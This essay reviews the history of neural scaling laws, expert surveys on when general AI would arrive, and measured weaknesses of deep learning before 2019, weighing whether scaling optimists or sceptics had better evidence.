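Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues noted in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that chips had become faster and networks deeper since 2012, but computer vision researchers still trained them on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, used an internal collection of 300 million images. A program had labelled the images, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a 101-layer network on this collection for two months, using 50 graphics processors, and completed less than half of their planned schedule.

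They then gave the network some further training and tested it on other tasks. On a standard test of finding objects in photographs, its score rose from 34.3 to 37.4 out of 100. Its accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. Training on 250 times as many images had therefore removed about one mistake in thirteen. When they repeated the experiment with 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, performance grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling of the data added about the same number of points.

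Sun and colleagues called the improvements "modest" for such an enormous increase in data, but they thought their results understated the benefit because they had taken their training settings from experience with a million images. Bigger networks also gained more from the extra data. A 152-layer network improved by 3 points on the object-detection test, compared with only 1.87 for a 50-layer one. An earlier group had trained on 100 million images and found that performance levelled off, which Sun and colleagues attributed mostly to its smaller networks. Anyone who enlarged the data without enlarging the network could easily have concluded that scaling didn't work.

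Hestness, Narang and colleagues went further in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), looking for a law that relates a network's error to the amount of training data. The team worked at Baidu, the Chinese internet company where Amodei had earlier helped to build a speech recognition system, and they note that the system's errors had fallen in a regular way as its training data grew. To find out whether this pattern was general, they trained networks for several kinds of task on 0.1 percent of the available data, then 0.2 percent, 0.4 percent and so on. At each step they searched for the network size that did best and measured its error on examples it hadn't seen. The project used about 50 years of processor time.

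In every area they tried, once there was enough data to learn anything, the error followed a power law:

ε(m) ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, ε is the error, α is a constant that depends on the task and the network's design, and β is the negative exponent that sets how quickly the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data. If β is −0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times as much.

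| Task | Measured exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | −0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Recognizing speech | −0.299 | about 10 times as much |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | about 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character of a text | −0.094 | about 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word of a text | −0.066 | about 36,000 times as much |

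For the two text-prediction tasks, the error in the table is the network's loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to whatever came next. Earlier theory had led researchers to expect exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that four times or twice the data would halve the error. The measured exponents were much closer to zero, and nobody could explain them.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs moved the curve down without making it steeper. Two different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. With that exponent, a new design that cuts the error by 5 percent helps about as much as doubling the data, however much data there already is.

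The power law didn't hold everywhere. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing, so a researcher with little data would have seen no progress. With enough data, the error must eventually stop falling, because some labels are wrong and no one can predict text perfectly, but this hadn't yet happened on any of the real tasks.

### A promise or a wall

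Suppose a network gets 40 percent of test questions wrong after training on a million examples, and the exponent is −0.1. The error rate falls to 20 percent with a billion examples, 10 percent with a trillion, and 5 percent with a quadrillion. On ordinary graph paper, this curve drops and then looks almost flat. If both axes are logarithmic, so that each step multiplies the value by ten, the same numbers form a straight line with no sign of leveling off.

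A skeptic could point to the cost. Each halving of the error takes a thousand times more data than the last, and no business or laboratory can pay for that for long. The problem looked worst for language, which seemed the area closest to general intelligence. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate. They also discussed ways of "beating" the power law, since a steeper slope would help far more than adding data. A reader could reasonably conclude from the paper that deep learning needed a new idea.

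An optimist would notice that the line was straight. Research on new designs depends on somebody having a good idea, but this way of improving networks needed only money and patience, and it worked for photographs, speech and text. A thousandfold increase in computation was also less absurd than it sounded. By OpenAI's figures from the following May, computation for the largest runs had been growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Data also proved easier to find than it had seemed. Hestness and colleagues had trained their word-predicting networks on fewer than half a billion words, so 36,000 times as much would be more than ten trillion. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

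The two readings differed mainly on whether a lower error would bring new abilities, though, and in 2017 there was almost no evidence on that. In 2020 Gwern argued that it should, in a passage that Liu reprints. A network that predicts text first learns crude facts, such as which letters are common, and these account for most of the early fall in error. Later gains come from rare and difficult cases. If one network guesses "he" or "she" at random and another always gets it right, their average errors differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, because pronouns make up so little of a text. The last small improvements may therefore need most of what people call understanding. The argument is persuasive, but it appeared a year after GPT-2 and was informed by it.

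In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that made the optimists' case from history. He argued that over seventy years, researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made early gains, and then lost to simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, all available to any reader in 2018. But Sutton credited search as well as learning, and search was the winning method in chess. The same history would have supported a prediction that some future system, not necessarily a neural network, would win by using more computation.

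The evidence at the end of 2017 made it hard to defend a near-zero probability that scaled-up deep learning would lead to general AI, though a probability of one half or lower was still reasonable. The measured trends covered separate skills, each with its own data and its own network, and predicting a machine that could do the full range of intellectual work meant extrapolating far beyond them.

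### What was missing until 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) supplied much of what the work at Baidu had lacked. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss fell as a power law in the number of weights (exponent 0.076), the amount of data (0.095) and the computation used in training (0.050), in each case as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

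These slopes are no more favorable than the earlier ones. At an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. But Hestness and colleagues had measured how error depends on data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had formulas for varying network size and data together, so a laboratory could now calculate the best way to spend a given budget. For ten times the computation, they recommended a network about five times as large, with only about twice the data. DeepMind researchers corrected that recommendation in 2022, finding that size and data should grow at about the same rate, but the general method remained in use.

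Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of a transformer hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. As the loss fell on web text, it fell about as much on books and encyclopedia articles, so the networks weren't just learning patterns specific to web text. This was better evidence for scaling than anything a doubter could have read in 2018.

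Even so, the paper left the main question open. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability. They also calculated that their formulas must stop holding at around a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten, because two of them make conflicting predictions past that size.

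Later work has supported the curves better than their interpretation. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), soon after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. There is now also some theory. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculated the exponent for data from two properties of a text: how fast the connection between two words weakens with distance, and how much easier the next word is to guess given more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely matched the results when they trained fairly small models on two collections of text.

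Others doubt that the cause lies in language itself. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks, sequences made by moving at random between linked points. They found power laws even when the data contained no power-law pattern. If that is right, the steady improvement is partly a property of how neural networks learn, which would help explain why Hestness and colleagues had found it in every area they tried.

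It is still difficult to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while average loss can fall smoothly as models grow, performance on particular tasks may rise steadily, stop rising or get worse. They trained a separate neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, and it was off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. A sceptic in 2017 could have objected that a falling error curve doesn't tell you which abilities you will get, and researchers were still working on that problem nine years later.

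### Right for partly wrong reasons

Gwern thinks that only about half of Legg's confidence came from trends in computing power, and the other half from neuroscience. In a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, Legg wrote that one of the big influences on him that year had been learning how much was already understood about the brain that should interest designers of general AI. He thought even a brief outline of it would fill a 20-page journal paper.

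That reason has not held up well. In Gwern's view, most of DeepMind's brain-inspired research is now forgotten or abandoned, and the transformer draws even less on biology than most designs do. The other early believers made mistakes too. Gwern thinks Moravec expected robots too soon and gave too little attention to training. He also points out that in 2013 Amodei seemed to expect neural networks to have no particular goals, or easily controlled ones, and to reason in transparent logical steps.

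This criticism is a little unfair to Moravec on training, because he wrote that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A computer as fast as Moravec estimated the brain to be would need a century to do that many, but one of his factory supercomputers would need about five weeks.

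But both Moravec and Legg made a more basic mistake about why computing power would grow. They expected the growth to come from cheaper chips, but from 2012 it came mostly from people spending more and using more chips at once, which neither man had allowed for. If companies had kept their budgets constant, networks as large as GPT-3 would have arrived much later.

This objection is a strong reason to be wary of the early believers' next forecast, since a person who reached the right answer through a mistaken theory of the brain may not do so again. But it does less to excuse the doubters. Someone who read Legg's post in 2009 and rejected the neuroscience still had to answer his separate argument about hardware.

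The objection hardly applies to the measurements by Hestness and colleagues, which didn't depend on any view of the brain and which any laboratory with enough processors could repeat. But Hestness and colleagues published them in December 2017, only fourteen months before GPT-2. For most of the 2010s, the case for expecting scaling to reach general AI consisted of an extrapolation about hardware, an argument about what neurons can do in a tenth of a second, and a series of impressive results on separate tasks.

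## What AI experts believed about the path to general AI

Most AI researchers of the 2010s expected general AI to take decades. This is well documented, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) counts 19 surveys on the subject, the first from the early 1970s. The same researchers' views on deep learning as a route to general AI are harder to establish, because the surveys were nearly all about when it would arrive rather than how.

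### A survey that asked about methods

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did ask about methods, in an online questionnaire they sent to four groups between late 2012 and spring 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Replies came from 72 of the 111 people at two Oxford conferences on general AI, 43 of the 88 at a Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Many people at the Thessaloniki conference distrusted big claims for the field. In total, 170 of 549 people replied, and more than two in five of them came from the Oxford conferences, where most people already thought the field should aim for general AI.

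Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked which approaches might contribute the most to HLMI, and respondents could select any number of 17 options.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, perception and reasoning in one system) | 42.0% |
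| Algorithms that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI that learns through a body) | 34.9% |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Other methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
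| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None, because nothing will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple programs acting together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

The 39.6 percent is the share of respondents who ticked the box for neural networks, not the probability they gave that neural networks would lead to general AI. The percentages add up to about 473, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. Someone would have ticked the neural networks box whether they gave neural networks a 90 percent chance of leading to general AI on their own or thought them one of five useful parts. Someone who left it empty may still have expected neural networks to help, but less than something else.

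Anyone who expected scaling to work should have ticked neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Müller and Bostrom don't report how many people ticked all three, but it was at most 35.5 percent, the share who ticked large datasets. Even people who ticked all three may have thought that cognitive science or some unknown method had to come first.

Some of the answers also seem unreliable. About 30 people ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven people answered "never" to the next question, which asked for the year in which HLMI would become as likely as not. Most of the 30 must have either skipped that question or contradicted themselves.

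Müller and Bostrom compiled the list from many sources and wrote that the particular options "are not of much significance". They included the question mainly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before naming a date. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a particular approach expected HLMI sooner or later than others did, and found no relevant correlation. People who chose neural networks were apparently no more optimistic about timing than those who didn't, which is a good reason to separate doubt about when general AI would arrive from doubt about whether deep learning would be enough to produce it.

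The table is more useful for comparing one approach with another. Neural networks got nearly twice as many ticks as either logic-based systems or algorithmic complexity theory, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Those two were the closest options on the list to the mathematics of ideal agents. The four groups gave similar answers, except that 46 percent of the people from the general AI conferences ticked whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited authors did. A reader in 2014 would have found no consensus behind neural networks, but also no sign that experts preferred logic.

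The survey's date limits what it can show about the rest of the decade. Müller and Bostrom sent the first questionnaires within weeks of the ImageNet result and the last ones months before DeepMind's first Atari paper. One respondent, quoted in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, was unsure which of two methods would succeed and thought people should try both.

### When experts expected general AI

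Experts' predicted dates depended a great deal on who was answering. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field, polled participants, who included every living member of the original workshop and a group of graduate students. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers and published some of them. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said more than 50 years, another 41 percent said never, and nine people said 25 years or less.

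Three years later, Seth Baum and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on general AI, who gave much earlier dates. They saw a 50 percent chance that a machine would pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040, and a 50 percent chance that one would do research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave similar dates. Their median estimates were a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

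The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed too many enthusiasts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked authors from two leading AI conferences and robotics researchers the same question about dates, with the same definition of HLMI. The median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2061 among the 200 AI researchers and 2065 among the 101 roboticists. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news article about a poker program, and their median was 2039, almost the same as that of Müller and Bostrom's experts. He was probably right about the enthusiasts, but they can't explain the whole difference, because the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had said 2050.

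Critics of Müller and Bostrom's survey also complained that it missed people who thought the subject foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous sceptic, refused to take part and told them that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored "the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the critics were right. A 2016 poll that Walsh describes gives some idea of how many sceptics there were. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, asked the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, when superintelligence would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than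 25 years, and 25 percent never. The "more than 25 years" answer covered both people who expected superintelligence in 2045 and people who expected it in 2500.

The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the choice of people. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Most forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and on average they gave this a 50 percent chance within 45 years. A smaller group forecast when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and on average they gave that a 50 percent chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the second date should not be later than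 the first. The forecasts for particular jobs look just as odd, with a median of between 80 and 124 years until machines could replace AI researchers, depending on where the respondent had studied as an undergraduate.

Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, so the most accomplished researchers had no distinct view, at least about dates, that an outsider could have adopted.

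Zhang and colleagues repeated much of this survey in the autumn of 2019, after GPT-2. Their 296 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The 2016 answers, calculated the same way, gave 2058. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the people who answered in 2016, and could match 49 of them across the two surveys. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance.

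Yet researchers had become much more optimistic about particular tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, by Zhang and colleagues' calculation, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with transformers may explain the change. If so, researchers noticed that language models were improving quickly but didn't think this brought general AI any closer. That fits with doubt that deep learning would be enough, but it also fits with people answering "about forty years" out of habit when asked about general AI.

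| Survey | Who answered | What they forecast | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 82% said over 50 years or never |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at a general AI conference | Nobel-quality research | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
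| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | about 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI researchers; 101 roboticists | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061; 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 attendees of three conferences | One system able to do 99% of paid tasks | about 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine learning researchers | Over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |

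The experts were less certain than the late dates may suggest. The respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. Two thirds of them also said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Someone who adopted the average expert's forecast in 2016 would have thought general AI unlikely to come soon, but would not have ruled it out within a decade.

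Grace and colleagues also showed the same people an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 percent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Safety researchers didn't defer to the experts on the value of working on it now.

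### What leading researchers said in 2018

Between February and August 2018, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen gave a year, nearly all on condition that Ford didn't attach their names to it, and five declined.

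The guesses were 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200. The mean is 2099 and the median 2093, both at least 25 years later than any date in the table of surveys above. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date and the roboticist Rodney Brooks the latest, both on the record. Four people expected human-level AI by 2040, and nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068. That looks more like two camps than one group spread around an average, though with only 18 people the gap may be due to chance.

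The conversations are more informative than the dates because Ford asked several people directly whether deep learning would lead to general AI. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, published when the book came out, reports that few of them thought it would do so on its own. Ford distinguished the deep learning specialists from a larger group who admired its results but would probably call it "one tool in the toolbox".

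Stuart Russell was one of the clearest doubters. He pointed out that AlphaGo and self-driving cars both combined deep learning with older methods of looking ahead. He called the idea of training a deep learning system to build a factory from billions of earlier examples "a complete pipe dream", because no such data exist and it would be a senseless way to build a factory even if they did. He thought the job needed a different type of AI, one that could represent knowledge and make plans. He believed some of the pieces had existed for decades, but that nobody had yet worked out how to combine them with deep learning's ability to learn.

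Doubts from the people who had built deep learning are more surprising. Yoshua Bengio said its concepts were "not enough to get us to AGI". He thought the field still lacked basic ingredients, such as a grasp of cause and effect. He said that progress kept revealing further obstacles, and he refused to guess when general AI would arrive. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook for several years, thought machines first had to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He expected this to take perhaps ten years and called it "just the first mountain we have to climb", with an unknown number behind it. He thought general AI might take 50 years or 100. Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google Brain and then led AI research at Baidu, thought the path to general AI was very unclear and hoped somebody would find something better than deep learning.

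Unlike Russell, Bengio and LeCun expected that whatever replaced the deep learning of 2018 would be deep learning too, though both doubted that the 2018 version was sufficient. Ford asked Bengio whether general AI would need a hybrid system, and Bengio said that researchers were extending the building blocks of deep learning to reasoning and planning. When Ford asked whether everything would then be neural networks with different designs, Bengio said yes and added that the brain is all neural networks. LeCun agreed that networks needed some built-in structure, but doubted that they would need much of it in the long run.

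Geoffrey Hinton held that view most firmly. "I don't believe hybrid systems are the answer," he told Ford. He compared people who wanted to add deep learning to rule-based AI to a car company that finally admits electric motors are good and uses one to inject petrol into the engine. But he thought it would be quite a long time before big networks could reason as well as people. He expected a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test in somewhere between 10 and 100 years, and saw only a very small chance of that happening before the end of the next decade.

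Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, came closest to saying that scale would be enough, but he was talking about reinforcement learning. He reasoned that because the brain uses a form of it, it seemed that "reinforcement learning is sufficient once you scale it up enough". Deep learning mattered because it had let DeepMind apply reinforcement learning to large problems. Hassabis added that many technical challenges remained. His milestones included learning abstract concepts, using knowledge from one task in another, and understanding language better, and he thought the field was a long way from those it had not yet reached.

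These interviews took place in the year of GPT-1. LeCun thought the missing ingredient was a way to learn by prediction, without human labels. Hinton explained to Ford that a network trained to predict the next word doesn't need human labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer. But LeCun thought people overrated language as a part of intelligence, and Bengio doubted that a computer could learn what words mean from lots of text alone, unless something linked them to images or actions. So two of the three best-known pioneers of deep learning expected progress from learning by prediction or from new kinds of network, and neither expected it to come mainly from text. An outsider who trusted them in 2018 would have studied neural networks, but probably not language models.

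### Whether anyone asked if deep learning would be enough

Apparently no survey of AI researchers before 2019 directly covered whether deep learning would be enough for general AI. Müller and Bostrom asked which methods might contribute the most. The questionnaire topics that Grace and colleagues list include the effect of better hardware and other inputs on the pace of research, but not whether existing methods would suffice. Walsh repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about dates but not their question about methods. Ford asked several people whether deep learning would be enough, but in open conversation and without counting the answers.

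The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey from the summer of 2018. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing power. About 51 percent said that progress would speed up by 100 percent or more, and the rest expected a smaller increase. Anyone who thought scaling was sufficient should have given a far higher answer, since with unlimited computing power only a shortage of data would limit the size of the networks researchers could train. Even doubling the pace would only reduce fifty years to twenty-five. At least half of the respondents therefore seem to have thought that general AI depended more on new ideas than on more computing power.

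The answers to another of their questions cast doubt on how carefully respondents had thought about this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed them OpenAI's chart of the growth in training computation and asked how likely the trend was to continue. In the combined forecast, it had a better than 75 percent chance of lasting another ten years. At one doubling every 3.5 months, ten years would bring about 34 doublings, or a twenty-billionfold increase. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, so even with chips a thousand times cheaper, the hardware for one run in 2028 would cost tens of trillions of dollars. If respondents had believed their own forecast, their median estimate of fifty years until a system could do 99 percent of paid tasks would imply very strongly that they didn't see computing power as the obstacle. More likely, they extended the straight line on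 the chart without working out what that would require.

Two expert panels also reported in these years, and neither encouraged readers to expect general AI from deep learning. In 2016 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, written by a panel of AI researchers. The panel credited deep learning mostly with advances in perception, such as recognising objects and speech, and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with long-term goals of their own. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, addressed the question directly in a report on AI for the Department of Defense, judging that deep learning might affect general AI "only modestly". JASON's members come from many fields, especially physics, so the report is better evidence of what well-informed outsiders concluded after listening to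 AI researchers than of what the researchers themselves thought.

There is strong evidence of widespread doubt among experts about when general AI would arrive. There is weaker evidence that they also doubted deep learning would be enough, if "deep learning" means larger versions of the methods of the time. There is much less evidence that they expected general AI to do without neural networks. In Ford's book, even Russell wanted to combine deep learning with other methods.

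### How much weight the experts' doubt deserves

Grace and colleagues themselves questioned how reliable expert forecasts were. A long-running study of political forecasts had found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict than politics. But progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods, and the average of many forecasts is usually much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. They suggested that later readers could test the respondents' reliability by comparing their forecasts for 32 narrower milestones with what actually happened.

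Some of these forecasts have been fairly accurate. Respondents expected it to take 3.6 years for a program to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. Other forecasts were too optimistic. Respondents expected it to take 5.6 years for a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, but no robot could do this at the start of 2022.

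The worst forecasts were about mathematics. Respondents expected AI to take 33.8 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Respondents expected AI to take 43.4 years, until about 2059, to routinely choose and prove theorems fit for the top journals, though only 31 people answered this question. The proofs of 2026 came 33 years before that date, but they don't quite meet the description, since people picked the famous problems and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Respondents were also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, because they placed research mathematics almost as far off as machines that could do every human task.

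These errors show that expertise in machine learning gave little protection against large mistakes about its future, though they don't show that the experts reasoned badly from what they knew in 2016. One could have suspected this at the time. The experts' answer moved from 45 years to 122 when the question was worded differently, so as a group they had no settled belief to report. In their own survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people asked for a year for each probability gave dates 57 percent sooner than people asked for a probability for each year, though the two questions are logically equivalent. An outsider in 2016 could sensibly have trusted experts about what existing networks got wrong, since that was their daily work, but their dates deserved much less trust. It would have been reasonable to conclude from the 2061 forecast only that nobody knew when general AI would arrive,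 and that it probably wouldn't be soon.

Later surveys make it harder to excuse the doubt as merely a lack of evidence at the time. In March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey that did ask about scaling. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047. They answered in April and May, before that autumn's proofs.

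This persistence may mean that something really is missing and that the experts have been right all along. The debate in 2026 gives them some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats whether scaling is enough as a central disagreement. It describes the optimists as expecting current designs to succeed, given enough data and additions such as tools, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning. A sceptic from 2015 could fairly answer that a neural network with tools and a method for reasoning is closer to what sceptics had asked for than to a bigger version of the ImageNet winner. An optimist could answer that most of the system's ability still comes from the network, and that people needed far fewer new ideas than the sceptics had expected.

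The other reading is that experts give much the same answer whatever happens. From 2016 to 2019 their date for general AI hardly moved, even though their forecast for when AI would write a bestselling novel came forward by 25 years. On this reading, if a safety researcher in 2015 found that most experts doubted deep learning, that was evidence about the field's habits more than about deep learning. To judge whether the doubt was well founded, the researcher would have had to look at what the networks of the time failed to do.

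## Measured weaknesses of deep learning before 2019

By 2018 anyone who doubted deep learning could cite published experiments in which neural networks failed at things people find easy. Many of the experimenters worked on neural networks and wanted to improve them. Their results are good evidence of what the networks of the time couldn't do. Their value as evidence about general AI depends on the cause of each failure. A larger network or a new training method might fix some failures, but others might never go away.

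### Hours of practice

DeepMind's 2015 Atari system did badly at Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The player has to plan several jumps ahead, because only white floes add a block, each one turns blue after a visit, and the player has to get inside the finished igloo before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used the game to compare how networks and people learn.

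DeepMind compared its network with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. After training on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours of play, the network scored less than 10 percent of the tester's score. Later versions reached 83 and 96 percent, but they also needed much more practice than the tester. The version that reached 83 percent scored 46 percent after 231 hours, 19 percent after 116 hours and under 3.5 percent after two hours, compared with about 1.5 percent for pressing buttons at random.

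Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of the paper's authors, then played the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional's average was 4,335. The test was informal, and Ullman's two earlier scores were only about 3,500, but the gap between minutes and hundreds of hours is too large for that to matter.

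Lake and colleagues thought that people and networks learned different kinds of things. A person who understands Frostbite can immediately switch to aiming for the lowest possible score, or to beating a friend by just a little, but the network would have needed retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because an adult comes to Frostbite with years of experience of objects, goals and other games, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that machines would also need to bring knowledge to a new task. They took no position on whether engineers should build that knowledge in or the machine should learn it. The Frostbite result is therefore weaker evidence against deep learning than it first appears, since a network can also learn from other material before it starts the task.

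Both remedies, better methods and earlier experience, have since worked to some extent. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a program that learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan. After two hours of play, its median score across 26 Atari games was above the human level. The gain came from a better method rather than a bigger network. Language models benefit from earlier experience: after training on an enormous amount of text, they can pick up many new tasks from an instruction or a few examples.

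Counting all that text, the gap between how much data people and machines learn from is wider than it was in 2016. Children have heard or read about 100 million words by their early teens, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on roughly a hundred thousand times as much text. Models also fail to build up experience on the job as a new employee would. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, calls this ability "continual learning" and thinks it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs" (large language models). Larger networks still needed a great deal of data, but laboratories could supply it because so much text turned out to be available.

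### Training that failed by chance

Alex Irpan, who worked on robots at Google Brain, made the best-known criticism from inside the field in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He wrote that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70 percent of the time.

He too criticized how much practice the systems needed. Rainbow, the best Atari system of the time, took 18 million frames for its median score across 57 games to reach human level. That is about 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games that most people pick up within minutes. It was still a big improvement, because the previous record was 70 million frames and DeepMind's 2015 network had not reached human level after 200 million.

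Irpan's second complaint was that training was unreliable. He had trained a network to balance a pendulum upright, one of the simplest control problems. He ran the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and all other randomness in the run. Three of the runs failed. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he wrote. In a published experiment with a simulated running robot, about a quarter of the runs failed in the same way.

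Runs that failed by chance slowed research down badly. When a run failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the program had a bug, the settings were wrong or the random seed was unlucky. If 30 percent of runs fail by chance, a correct program fails twice in a row about one time in eleven, so every experiment needs many repetitions. Irpan expected to reproduce another group's method in two or three weeks, but it took him six.

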